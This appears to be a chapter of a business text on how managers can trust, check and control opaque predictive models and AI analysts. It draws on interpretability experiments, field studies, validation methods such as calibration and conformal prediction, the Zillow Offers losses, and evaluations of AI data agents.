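In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) examined all four outcomes in experiments with 3,800 people. In the first experiment, 1,250 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Four groups had help from a linear regression. It used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model.

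Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the four groups with a model received the same prediction for all but one apartment. Any difference between these groups therefore came from how the screen presented the model. After ten practice apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

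People who saw the two coefficients were clearly the best at predicting the model's answer, but people who saw all eight coefficients were worse at it than those who saw none. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who saw the two coefficients began to give estimates close to the model's before seeing its prediction. They had probably learned the coefficients, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

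Being able to foresee the model's answer did not make people accept it more. On the ten ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-input model stayed no closer to its predictions than people with the hidden eight-input model stayed to theirs. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of $50,000 but could have missed a smaller one.

The last two apartments tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula added $1,050,000 for its bathrooms and only $726,000 for its floor area, which made the predicted price too high. People who could see the coefficients gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who could not. For the real apartment, the difference between the two groups was too small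 to distinguish from chance.

People with a model priced the ordinary apartments more accurately than people without one, though they would have done even better by copying its predictions. On the real apartment with two bathrooms, the group without a model did best. How the screen displayed the model made little difference to accuracy on ordinary apartments, except that people who saw eight coefficients did somewhat worse than the rest. The researchers found this exception only when they went back over the data, but it appeared again in their second experiment, which repeated the first with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high.

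### Why the formula hid the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. They also suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. People who could see the formula expected, correctly, that the model would predict a very high price, and that guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People who could not see the formula wrongly assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, so the guess on their screen was lower and more sensible.

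Their third experiment changed the order of the steps. A thousand new participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard that there was a model, and then revised their estimates. The visible formula no longer made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. This experiment also measured acceptance in a second way, as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's answer − first estimate|.

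If a manager puts a customer's risk of leaving at 20%, the model predicts 60% and she settles on 50%, she has moved 30 of the 40 points toward the model's answer, so the weight she gives it is 0.75. People gave about the same weight to the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input model. Labeling the hidden model "Model" or "Human Expert" made no significant difference to the weight either.

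The fourth experiment had 800 participants and did not ask them to guess the model's prediction. Half of them saw a red message whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who could see the formula were again worse at correcting the inflated prices than people who could not. Both groups corrected more when they saw the message, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

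The harm returned even though people had made no guess, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues favour information overload, but this experiment used only the two-input model, and two coefficients are not much to take in. People may instead have seen the formula as a reason for the high price, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each do come to more than a million dollars. The warning would help under either explanation, so the experiment does not distinguish between them.

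A company can use the result without settling that question. A manager could write down her own estimate before she opens the program, and the program could flag cases unlike those in its training data.

### Handbags, and overruling a model one understands

The participants in these experiments were paid a few dollars to price apartments, so professionals may behave differently. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment at a large fashion company whose employees decide how many of each product to send to each shop. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an account of the study published by MIT's business school, identifies the company as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade.

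For half of the decisions, employees received a recommendation from a simple rule, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, it came from a hard-to-follow machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. When employees felt that demand was very uncertain, they accepted the model's recommendations more often than the rule's.

They also performed better with the opaque model. Where the two tools were about equally good, overruling the simple rule led to more empty shelves, fewer items sold and lower revenue. Brown gives only the direction of these effects, not their size, so it is unclear whether they are large enough to influence a company's choice of software.

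To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten who made the stocking decisions, two managers and two developers. They call what they found overconfident troubleshooting, in which someone rejects a recommendation because she believes she understands the workings behind it better than she does. Suppose the simple rule gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the last three weeks, and a shop sold 10, 20 and 30 handbags, with the 10 most recent. The rule recommends

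0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 17.

An employee can see that last week's 10 pulled the rule's figure down. She remembers that it rained, decides that the 10 was a fluke and sends 25. She may be right, but she could have found an explanation like this for almost any figure. The interviews suggest that employees often came up with such explanations and then overrode the rule. They had no basis for doing this with the opaque model, because they couldn't see what had produced its figure.

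The interviews also indicated that respected peers had helped to develop and test the opaque model, and that other employees took this as a sign that it was sound. DeStefano and colleagues call this social proofing the algorithm. It seems a sensible way to decide whom to believe, provided that the peers really tested the model.

The experiment is also harder to interpret because the two tools differed in whether people could follow them, how much data they used and who had helped to build them. The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of peer involvement and an inability to question the model. The field experiment therefore cannot show how much employees would have resisted the opaque model if someone had explained it to them.

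### The same advice with different explanations

Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues ran a fairer test in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), keeping the model the same and changing only the explanation. Their 609 participants, all college graduates, each played a bread shop manager who had to order loaves each day before knowing the demand. For 30 of the 45 days, most of them first entered their own order, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and chose between the two. A control group had no algorithm.

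Good advice often looks bad in this task. Suppose a loaf costs €1 and sells for €3, leftovers are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 50 to 950. An extra loaf adds to expected profit if the chance of selling it is above one third, so the best order is 650. On a day when customers want 500 loaves, an order of 650 earns €850, while an order of 500 would have earned €1,000. But over many days, an order of 650 earns about €700 a day and an order of 500 about €660. A manager who compares each recommendation with that day's demand will think the algorithm keeps ordering too much.

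The participants did not know how demand varied. For half of them it stayed between 450 and 550, and for the others it ranged from 50 to 950. They saw different information about the same algorithm:

| Information about the algorithm | Followed it, steady demand | Followed it, erratic demand | Trust at the end (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description only | 40.1% | 50.1% | 4.09 |
| Why it recommends what it does | 41.7% | 50.8% | 4.19 |
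| How it works, step by step | 29.9% | 46.1% | 3.93 |
| Both explanations | 33.5% | 37.8% | 4.33 |
| Its running profit beside the participant's own | 41.2% | 54.8% | 4.84 |

Across both kinds of demand, people with the fullest explanation followed the advice 35.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% for people with only a general description. The drop for the step-by-step explanation alone was smaller and could more easily be due to chance. Altintas and colleagues conclude from participants' comments that people who learned how the algorithm calculates an order came to believe they could calculate a better one. Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm did.

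Participants facing erratic demand would have earned 27% more if they had always followed the advice, but those facing steady demand would have earned only 3% more. The researchers compared the explanations by how often people followed the advice and how much they trusted it, not by profit, so the experiment is better evidence about acceptance than about good decisions.

The last column of the table gives a reason not to judge a tool by a survey. Participants with erratic demand followed the algorithm more often than those with steady demand, but rated their trust in it a full point lower. They may have trusted their own judgement even less. The group that saw the running profit reported the most trust, but the researchers recruited it four months after the others, so the comparison is not strictly randomised.

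### Learning from outcomes

Showing people how well a model's answers turn out is an alternative to explaining them. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared the two in experiments with 800 and 711 people, who predicted whether speed-dating couples would want a second date. Participants predicted alone, then revised their predictions after seeing a model's. Some also saw a bar chart of the inputs that mattered most to the model, either in general (from SHAP) or for that couple (from LIME). Some learned what the couple had decided after each revised prediction.

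Learning the outcomes raised the weight of advice in both experiments, by between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation. The charts had about half that effect or less, and their effect was not consistent across the two experiments. People's errors fell by 14.6% when they saw only the model's predictions, 17.0% when they also saw the general chart, 15.8% with the chart for the couple, and 18.5% with outcomes but no chart. The differences between charts and no charts could have been due to chance. The advantage of seeing outcomes was statistically significant in the first experiment but not in the second.

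Outcomes could also mislead people. After someone followed the model and ended up further from the truth, she followed it less on the next couple, although the model was still more accurate than she was on average. One bad result is weak evidence against a model that is right most of the time, but people seem to react to it strongly.

Business outcomes also take longer to appear. The telephone company has to wait 90 days to learn whether a customer left. If it called her with an offer in the meantime and she stayed, nobody knows whether the model was wrong or the call persuaded her.

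Explanations slightly raised acceptance in the dating task, had no effect in the apartment task and lowered it in the bread shop. People do not seem to resist a model simply because they can redo its calculation. The two-input apartment formula was the easiest to redo, yet people followed it as closely as the hidden one. The other two results do fit that idea, since a step-by-step description lets people redo the calculation and a bar chart does not. The type of task may matter as much as the type of explanation.

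### What one answer suggests about the next

Learning from outcomes works only if people draw the right conclusions about new cases. This is harder with a language model, which may answer a question about tax law and then one about late deliveries. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how seeing a model get one question right or wrong changes people's expectations of how it will do on another. They collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks.

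People generalised in consistent ways, so the researchers could predict their judgements. The language models' successes and failures did not follow the same pattern. Where mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it. This can happen if its good answers lead people to give it questions they would have kept from the weaker model.

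The models in that study, such as GPT-4, are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But a manager still has to decide which questions to give an AI analyst, and she probably bases that decision on her experience with people. She can trust a colleague who can explain a complicated contract to count the customers who signed it, but an AI analyst that explains the contract well may still count some of them twice.

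### Experts who question the answer, and experts who replace it

In a company, other people usually handle an answer before a manager acts on it. Long field studies have examined what those people do with it. These studies cannot isolate causes as an experiment can, but they show how people work with opaque tools over months.

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The departments used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer and lung cancer and to estimate bone age. In all three, the tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgements and came without an explanation, which left the radiologists less certain.

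Only the lung cancer specialists regularly used the tool's results in their final judgements. They worked to relate those results to their own knowledge, which the researchers call interrogating the AI. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this. The tools were opaque in all three departments, so opacity alone does not prevent experts from using an answer critically. But the lung cancer specialists could question the tool's results only because they could read the scan themselves, and a manager looking at a churn score has no comparable evidence to check. The study compared ways of working and did not establish that any department's diagnoses became more accurate.

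Managers may instead rely on an intermediary. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) describes a 31-month study of the Dutch police as they introduced a learning algorithm to predict crime. Intelligence officers had the job of translating the predictions for police managers. At first they simply passed the predictions on. Later they began to interpret them, and eventually they selected what the managers should see and replaced the algorithm's predictions with their own judgement.

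The officers could not see how the algorithm worked either, but the managers still depended on them. The officers' judgement may well have been better than the predictions, since they knew the neighbourhoods. But a model's track record applies only to its own answers. If an analyst at the telephone company removes customers she thinks are loyal without telling the manager, the manager receives a list whose accuracy nobody has tested.

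### Conditions that disappear on the way up

An answer can also lose its conditions as it passes through an organisation, even if nobody replaces it. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, uses the term "qualification attrition" for the weakening or loss of assumptions, uncertainty, dissent and other conditions as people and systems select and summarise information. In Hill's example, an analysis finds with moderate confidence that option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a certain supplier remains available. The executive is told only that the analysis identifies option A as optimal.

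Small omissions can add up even when every summary is reasonable. As an invented example, suppose an analysis has four important conditions and is summarized three times before it reaches an executive. If each condition has an 80% chance of being included in each summary, independently of the others, a given condition reaches the executive with a probability of 0.8³, or about 51%. All four reach the executive only about 7% of the time.

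Hill uses the term "formation–authorisation gap" for the difference between the grounds that a sound decision requires and those that the person who approves it can find, understand and challenge. Hill distinguishes this gap from shortening, because a one-page summary can keep every condition that matters, while an 80-page report can make the most important one hard to find.

An executive can therefore be poorly informed even when a model is explainable, because the explanation may not reach her. An opaque model may do less harm if she receives its test results and known limits in full. The conflicting answers about trading volume in the previous section could easily mislead her if they were passed on incompletely. For example, "volume rose 6.1% a year when measured in dollars" becomes misleading if someone leaves out the last four words.

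The theory has no direct evidence yet. Hill calls it a conceptual synthesis and describes its causal relationships as proposed rather than measured. Hill also grants that the same thing happened before AI, when people wrote all the summaries, so a study would have to compare AI summaries with human ones. Researchers could record which conditions remain in each successive version of a recommendation. They could then check whether executives who see fewer of the conditions rely more often on poorly supported claims, even when the original analyses were equally good. If not, the theory would add little to the familiar observation that some analyses are bad and some people trust them too much.

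AI could plausibly worsen the problem by producing more summaries more quickly, in prose that looks complete. It could also reduce the problem, since a company can instruct a language model to keep a list of conditions attached to every version, but neither effect has been established.

### Where explanations do help

The negative results come largely from studies of people without special knowledge of the task. Ahn and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang and Yin in which explanations did not help people decide when to rely on a model in a subject they knew little about. In a more familiar subject, two of the four kinds of explanation helped slightly, both of which listed how much the inputs mattered. The other two, which showed similar past cases or what would have to change for a different answer, did not help in either subject.

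Another study that Ahn and colleagues cite found that even data scientists tended to trust SHAP and similar tools too much and to misuse them. A technical expert also needs to know something about the business to see that an input's large share makes no sense.

Earlier research gives a more favourable picture, but much of it measured whether people accepted the model. Altintas and colleagues list studies in which people relied more on a model once they knew more about it, for example in detecting deception and in clinical diagnosis. Greater reliance is an improvement if people had been ignoring good advice, but it makes their judgement worse if they were already inclined to follow the model too far.

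Seeing how a model works can be useful even when it doesn't improve people's judgement in individual cases. Staff who have to apply a rule without a computer need one they can remember, and the apartment experiments support using short, visible models for that. A court or a bank may also have to show that a model does not use a forbidden input such as race.

Explanations seem most useful to people who are looking for a model's faults and have time to find them. The researchers who ran the apartment experiments could tell from the model's coefficients that extra bathrooms would produce absurd prices. They used this knowledge to design an apartment that would expose the flaw, which they say would have been harder if the model had been hidden. The participants saw the same coefficients, but their task was to price apartments rather than to look for flaws.

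## How can a manager check an answer without following its reasoning?

A manager can check an opaque model's track record by comparing its answers with what happened, even if she doesn't know which inputs mattered. People can judge a weather forecaster in much the same way without knowing any meteorology. But there are several ways to make the comparison, and they establish different things.

### Held-out cases and a simple rival

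The usual first check is a test on held-out data. The telephone company could train its churn model on customers from January to June and test it on customers from October. The result estimates how often the model will be right about new customers, provided they resemble October's.

The estimate becomes too favourable if the company keeps using the same held-out customers to choose between models. Suppose 20 models are all really 80% accurate, and the company tests each on the same 200 customers. Chance typically moves each result by about three percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will look about 85% accurate. To avoid this, the company can set aside another group of customers and use it only to test the chosen model. Held-out data also won't reveal the problem with an input such as "final bill issued", because the old records contain it for the held-out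 customers too.

An accuracy figure means little until the manager has compared it with a simple alternative. In the invented churn data, 1,025 of 10,000 customers left, so a program that always answers "stays" is 89.75% accurate. The learned model with its 30% threshold is 90.75% accurate, only one point better. If the held-out customers have the same mix, however, the model's list is much more useful than that one point suggests:

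| Whom the company calls | Calls | Customers called who would leave | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,025 | 10% |
| Everyone who complained | 2,000 | 525 | 26% |
| Everyone above 30% risk | 500 | 300 | 60% |

If the company can make 2,000 calls, the model's advantage over the old rule nearly disappears. The 2,000 customers it ranks highest are exactly the ones who complained, so the model only adds an order in which to call them. The manager should compare the two methods at the number of calls she can make.

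### Do the percentages mean what they say?

A model is calibrated if its percentages match what happens. For example, about 60 of every 100 customers given a 60% risk of leaving should leave. Calibration matters when the manager uses the percentage itself, for instance to weigh the expected loss from a customer leaving against the cost of a discount. To check it, the company takes customers whose data wasn't used to build the model, groups them by stated risk, and counts how many in each group left.

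The groups have to be fairly large. With only 50 customers whose predictions are near 60%, the observed share could range from about 46% to 74% by chance alone.

A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell which customers are more likely to leave. A program that gives everyone a risk of 10.25% is perfectly calibrated on the invented data, but it doesn't help the company decide whom to call. A calibrated figure can also hide differences within a group. If half the customers given a 60% risk live in cities and 80% of them leave, while the other half live in the country and 40% of them leave, the average is still 60%. The company would find this difference only by checking the two halves separately.

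### A margin of error from past mistakes

Forecasts of sales or stock usually arrive as a single number. Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, turns that number into a range by using the model's past errors. Suppose a shop wants a range that contains the actual demand for coats at least 90% of the time:

1. It takes 99 past forecasts for days that the model did not see in training, and calculates the size of each error, |actual demand − forecast|.
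2. It sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. It takes the 90th smallest, which might be 25 coats.
4. It adds this error to the next forecast and subtracts it. A forecast of 120 coats becomes a range of 95 to 145.

To see why the 90th is the right one, add the new day's error, which nobody knows yet, to the 99 old ones. If the new day resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It falls within the range if it takes one of the first 90 places, and the chance of that is 90 in 100. Ties can only raise the chance. In general, for n past errors and a wanted coverage of 1 − α, the shop takes the error with rank

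k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The argument does not depend on how the model works, so it holds for an experienced shopkeeper's guesses as well as for a neural network, though the range will be wide if the model is poor.

The 90% is an average over many possible sets of 99 past errors. For one particular set, the true coverage will usually be between about 83% and 95%. The 90% is also an average over different kinds of day. A range that contains the actual demand on every day from Sunday to Friday, but on only 30% of Saturdays, still has 90% coverage, because (6 × 100% + 30%) / 7 = 90%. A shop that does most of its business on Saturdays should calculate a separate range for them, which requires errors from enough past Saturdays.

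The method also fails if new cases stop resembling old ones. For example, the algorithm's errors in an ordinary autumn may differ from its errors in the week a competitor opens next door.

### How much do 150 correct answers prove?

For some answers, a person can establish the truth by hand. An AI analyst that sorts support tickets by type is an example, since an employee can read a ticket and decide whether the label is right. Suppose she checks 150 randomly chosen tickets and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is

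(1 − p)¹⁵⁰.

If the error rate were 2%, the chance of finding no mistakes would be about 5%. At any higher rate the chance would be lower, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than about 2%. When the checks find no mistakes, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives this limit approximately. Among 10,000 tickets, an error rate of 2% would mean 200 wrong labels. A company that needs to rule out an error rate above 0.1% has to check about 3,000 tickets without finding a mistake.

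The employee has to choose the tickets at random. If the employee checks the 150 shortest tickets, or the ones the agent marked as certain, the result applies only to tickets of that kind. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally, although mislabelling a complaint about a typing error matters less than mislabelling one about a data leak.

### Testing the decision instead of the answer

A correct prediction that a customer will leave does not show that a call would keep her. A randomised trial can test whether calls help. Suppose the telephone company takes 4,000 customers with a 60% risk of leaving and calls a randomly chosen half. If 1,200 of the uncalled customers and 1,080 of the called customers leave, the departure rate is 60% without a call and 54% with one. The margin of error on this difference is about three percentage points, so the effect is probably real. With only 500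 customers in each group, the same difference could have been chance.

The company could run the same trial on customers whose risk of leaving is 15%. If calls lowered that risk to 7%, calling these customers would keep more of them than making the same number of calls to customers at 60%, even though the model is right about who is more likely to leave. The company could not have learned this from any test on held-out data if it had never called anyone before.

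To run a trial, the company has to leave some customers uncalled even though it believes a call might keep them, and wait 90 days for the result. The result is also specific to the offer the callers made.

### When the recorded outcome misleads

All these checks depend on what the company has recorded as the truth, which is sometimes itself an opinion. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed managers at a large American hospital who were evaluating AI tools for radiology. The tools' reported accuracy came from comparing their output with experts' labels, and the managers came to doubt that these labels captured what good radiologists do when a case is uncertain. If two experts agree on 85% of images, a tool that copies one of them perfectly will be 100% accurate against her labels but 85% accurate against her colleague's. Before trusting an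 accuracy figure, a manager should ask who decided the right answers and how often two such people agree.

The record can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The model predicted the cost of a patient's care, as a stand-in for the patient's need for care, and it predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

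This model would have passed a test on held-out costs. The researchers exposed the problem by comparing its scores with a different measure, the number of chronic illnesses. The telephone company could likewise check whether customers with a low churn risk keep all their lines or only one.

Some outcomes are missing because of the company's own decisions. A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it accepts them. If it accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 5% of them default, it sees 30 defaults. The 400 people it turned down might all have repaid, or all have defaulted, so the default rate among all applicants could be anything from 3% to 43%. The lender therefore can't tell whether its model wrongly rejects good customers. It could find out by accepting a small random sample of the people the model would reject, though it would lose money on some of those loans.

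Acting on an answer can also change the outcome used to check it. If the algorithm predicts that a customer will leave and a call persuades them to stay, the prediction looks like a false alarm in the records. A model retrained on these records may then wrongly predict that similar customers will stay without a call. A manager can avoid this problem by running a randomised trial and checking the predictions against the group that was not called, since its outcomes show what happens without a call.

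Finally, the outcomes may arrive too late. The relationship between inputs and outcomes can change over time, and so can the cases themselves. Statisticians call this drift. If a model predicts which customers will leave within 90 days, a company testing it in June can only use predictions from March or earlier. If a competitor cut its prices in May, the June result will already be partly out of date.

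### Zillow's home-buying business

Several of these problems occurred together at Zillow, an American property website. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes for cash, renovated and resold them. In November 2021 it decided to close the business.

Zillow already published an estimate of what each home was worth, the Zestimate. According to Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021, the Zestimate's median error was 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. But Zillow Offers needed to forecast the price a home would bring three to six months later. Zillow Group (2021) told investors on a conference call that it had planned to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on the homes it sold. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said the company had used historical data and simulations to test whether its forecasts were accurate enough.

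Such a plan can work despite errors of several per cent on single homes if the errors are independent. Zillow sold 3,032 homes in the third quarter of 2021 (Michigan Public, 2021). With a typical error of 10% per home, the average over that many homes would be off by only about 0.2 percentage points. But a change in the whole market shifts all the forecast errors in the same direction.

Zillow's margin was +5.76% in the second quarter of 2021, and the company expected a margin between −5% and −7% in the fourth. Allen Parker, the finance chief, said on the call that the forecasts had not kept up when prices were rising quickly, and that price growth then slowed sharply. The second-quarter profit was therefore also partly a forecast error, and it was almost as far from break-even as the expected loss. A manager who looks for mistakes only where the company lost money would miss an error like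 that. Parker also said the company had decided to buy faster after its first-quarter results.

On the same day, Zillow Group (2021) reported an immediate loss of $304 million from buying homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to take over.

Zillow's forecasts may have been less accurate in use than in tests because owners chose which offers to accept. Only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted it. Suppose a third of offers are 5% too low, a third are right and a third are 5% too high. The average error is zero, but if owners refuse the low offers and accept the rest, the company overpays by 2.5% on average. A test on all homes would not reveal this. Zillow did not name owners' choices as a cause, so this explanation is only a possibility.

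Accounts of what went wrong differ. When Zillow paused its purchases in October 2021, it cited a backlog of renovations and a shortage of labour and supplies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that it soon became clear the company had misread the market and overpaid. Two weeks after the pause, Barton said the business was closing mainly because prices were unpredictable, though he also mentioned the backlog.

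Investors who sued Zillow blame its managers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024). They allege that managers raised the algorithm's offers by up to 7% under Project Ketchup, a programme meant to catch up with competitors, and that purchases more than doubled in one quarter. They also allege that Zillow cut contractors' pay and the scope of their jobs, so that many contractors turned down work and unsold houses piled up.

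According to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, the investors also say that the algorithms had underestimated the rise in prices, which left Zillow short of its buying targets. If so, raising the offers may have been a reasonable correction at first and turned into overpayment when price growth slowed.

The courts have not settled which account is right. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit let the investors sue as a group, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision on 5 October 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026). Neither court decided whether the allegations are true. Zillow's lawyer argued on appeal that the company's struggles with pricing were already public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zillow’s Appeal of Investor Class Status Stumbles Before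 Court*.

For a single home, the possible causes add up:

shortfall against plan = (price paid − algorithm's offer) + (forecast resale price − actual resale price) + (actual costs − planned costs).

Suppose the algorithm offers $300,000 for a home, forecasts a resale price of $330,000 and allows $30,000 for costs, so the company would break even. A manager raises the offer by $10,000, the home sells for $320,000, and the costs come to $35,000. The company loses $25,000, of which $10,000 comes from the manager's increase, $10,000 from the error in the price forecast and $5,000 from the extra costs.

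A manager cannot tell from the total loss alone which of these causes produced it. Raising every offer by 7% would have produced a loss of about the size Zillow expected, even with perfect forecasts. Forecasts of resale prices that were 6% or 7% too high would have done the same without any increase in the offers. To tell the two apart, a company has to save the algorithm's answer before anyone changes it.

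The cost of an error also depends on how much money the company risks on the answer, which managers decide. Barton said on the call that Zillow could solve its forecasting problems in most markets, but not the problem of how much capital it would have to risk. He thought the business would have to be ten or twenty times larger to offer competitive prices. Zillow was then trying to sell about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion. A 6% error on that amount would be $168 million. At ten to twenty times the size, the same error would be about $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion, compared with the $3.2 billion Zillow held in cash and investments.

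Even the forecast of the losses was wrong. Zillow Group's *Zillow 4Q21 Shareholder Letter* (2022) reported that the remaining homes were selling faster and on better terms than projected. The home-buying business still lost more than $880 million in 2021, according to The Real Deal (2022).

### Reviewing an AI analyst's steps

A manager often can't check an AI analyst's answer against a later outcome. If the analyst reports that revenue grew by 4% last quarter, nothing that happens next quarter will show whether it added up the right invoices. But a reviewer can check the saved queries and their results.

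Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, propose grading four things separately:

- **Question interpretation:** whether the agent understood which quantity, period and customers the question was about.
- **Data sourcing:** whether it used the right tables, filters and calculations.
- **Reasoning:** whether the results support what it concluded, especially about causes.
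- **Output:** whether the written answer is complete, readable and suitably qualified.

Researchers at Thumbtack, an online marketplace for local services, tested an internal agent with 50 business questions. For the ten finance questions, experts had detailed how a good analyst would proceed, including which tables to use. One question was how first-quarter revenue compared with the year before. In a typical run, the agent's revenue figures were within about 0.3% of the experts' answer. But it had not used the prescribed table or split revenue into the number of projects and the revenue per project.

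The missing split matters if the manager wants to know why revenue changed. Like the retailer that sold fewer coats at a higher price, a company can earn more from fewer projects. An agent that reports only total revenue doesn't show this.

In all 30 finance runs with the more capable of two model configurations, the agent produced a complete and plausible answer. But it used a table other than the prescribed one in 15 runs and skipped the expected split in 27. These figures count departures from what Thumbtack's experts wanted, not wrong answers.

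The method also allows for answers that a reviewer cannot grade, which the researchers report separately as unknown instead of counting them as failures. The other grades count as 1 for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no. If a reviewer checks ten answers and records four yes, two partly, two no and two unknown, the score is 5/8, or 62.5%, and it covers 80% of the answers. Without the 80% figure, a reviewer who could judge only the easy answers might report an excellent score.

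The agent answered each question three times in each configuration. The saved records showed where the runs diverged, whereas running several agents shows how far the final numbers spread. On 41 of the 50 questions, the more capable configuration changed which tables it used or how it interpreted the question between runs. The study covers one company and one agent, and an expert needed a few hours per question to write and review the detailed finance answers. A company would probably reserve that effort for questions that managers ask often or that involve a lot of money.

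A narrower check compares the written answer with the computation behind it. At Thumbtack, the more capable configuration flatly contradicted its own query results in 11 of 150 runs. A reviewer could find these contradictions without knowing the right answer. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) add a check of whether the query does what the user asked. In their example, an analyst asks which region had the highest average revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. An agent could wrongly include the trial accounts in its query and still name the right region if they made no difference that quarter. The same query might return the wrong region the next quarter.

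They measure how often this happens as

share of correct answers with an invalid computation = correct answers whose computation fails the check / all correct answers.

Claude Haiku 4.5 answered between 20 and 24 of 100 database questions correctly, depending on the wording of its instructions. An automatic checker compared the queries behind those correct answers with reference queries, and between 46% and 59% failed the check. The samples are so small that the true shares could be anywhere from about 26% to 79%. Some of the rejected queries may also have been valid, because the checker rejected any query it could not confirm was equivalent to the reference. The experiment shows that a correct answer can come from a query that fails the check, but it doesn't establish how often correct answers rest on faulty queries.

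Dutta and Moharir suggest that the agent should write a short specification alongside or before its query, listing the tables, filters, grouping and calculation it plans to use. By default, it would do this before seeing any values, so that it could not adjust the plan to fit a result. They did not test whether this timing helps. A manager who cannot read a query can read "active customers, no trial accounts, revenue divided by number of customers", and software or a colleague can check that the query matches it. She would still need to find out whether the customer table is complete, because a query can follow the specification exactly and still miss every customer the sales team forgot to enter.

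## How can a manager control the way information is combined?

Besides checking a model's answers, a manager can decide what it predicts, which inputs it receives, what relationships it may learn and what people may do with its answers. She can do this without following the weights of a neural network. But none of these decisions gives her complete control, and some make the answers less accurate.

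### The target and the threshold

Training adjusts every weight to predict the target, so a new target can change the whole model. If the telephone company replaces "cancelled within 90 days" with "cancelled or moved most of her lines within 90 days", the customer who keeps one of her five lines counts as leaving. Training will then favour whatever combination of inputs identifies customers like her, and nobody at the company needs to know that combination beforehand.

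Changing the outcome that the algorithm predicts still doesn't let the manager choose how much each input will count. The company also needs records of the new outcome for past customers and has to build a new track record. The target closest to its decision, whether a call would keep the customer, is the most expensive because the company can learn it only from randomised trials.

The threshold is much cheaper to change. Suppose a call costs €6, persuades one leaver in ten to stay, and each customer who stays is worth €200. Calling a customer whose risk of leaving is p pays if

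p × 0.1 × €200 > €6,

which is true when p is above 30%. If a competitor's offers halve the callers' success rate, the threshold rises to 60%, and calls to the riskiest group only break even. The manager can make this change in a minute without retraining anything. But it affects only how far down the list the callers go, not the order of the customers on it.

### Taking an input away

If the company removes an input, the model can no longer use it directly. This can make the model much less accurate when the input is part of an interaction. Without the price-rise input, the churn model can use only whether a customer complained. Of the 2,000 customers who complained, 525 left, so the model gives everyone who complained a risk of about 26%. Nobody is above the 30% threshold any more, so the company calls no one, not even the customers whom the full model put at 60%.

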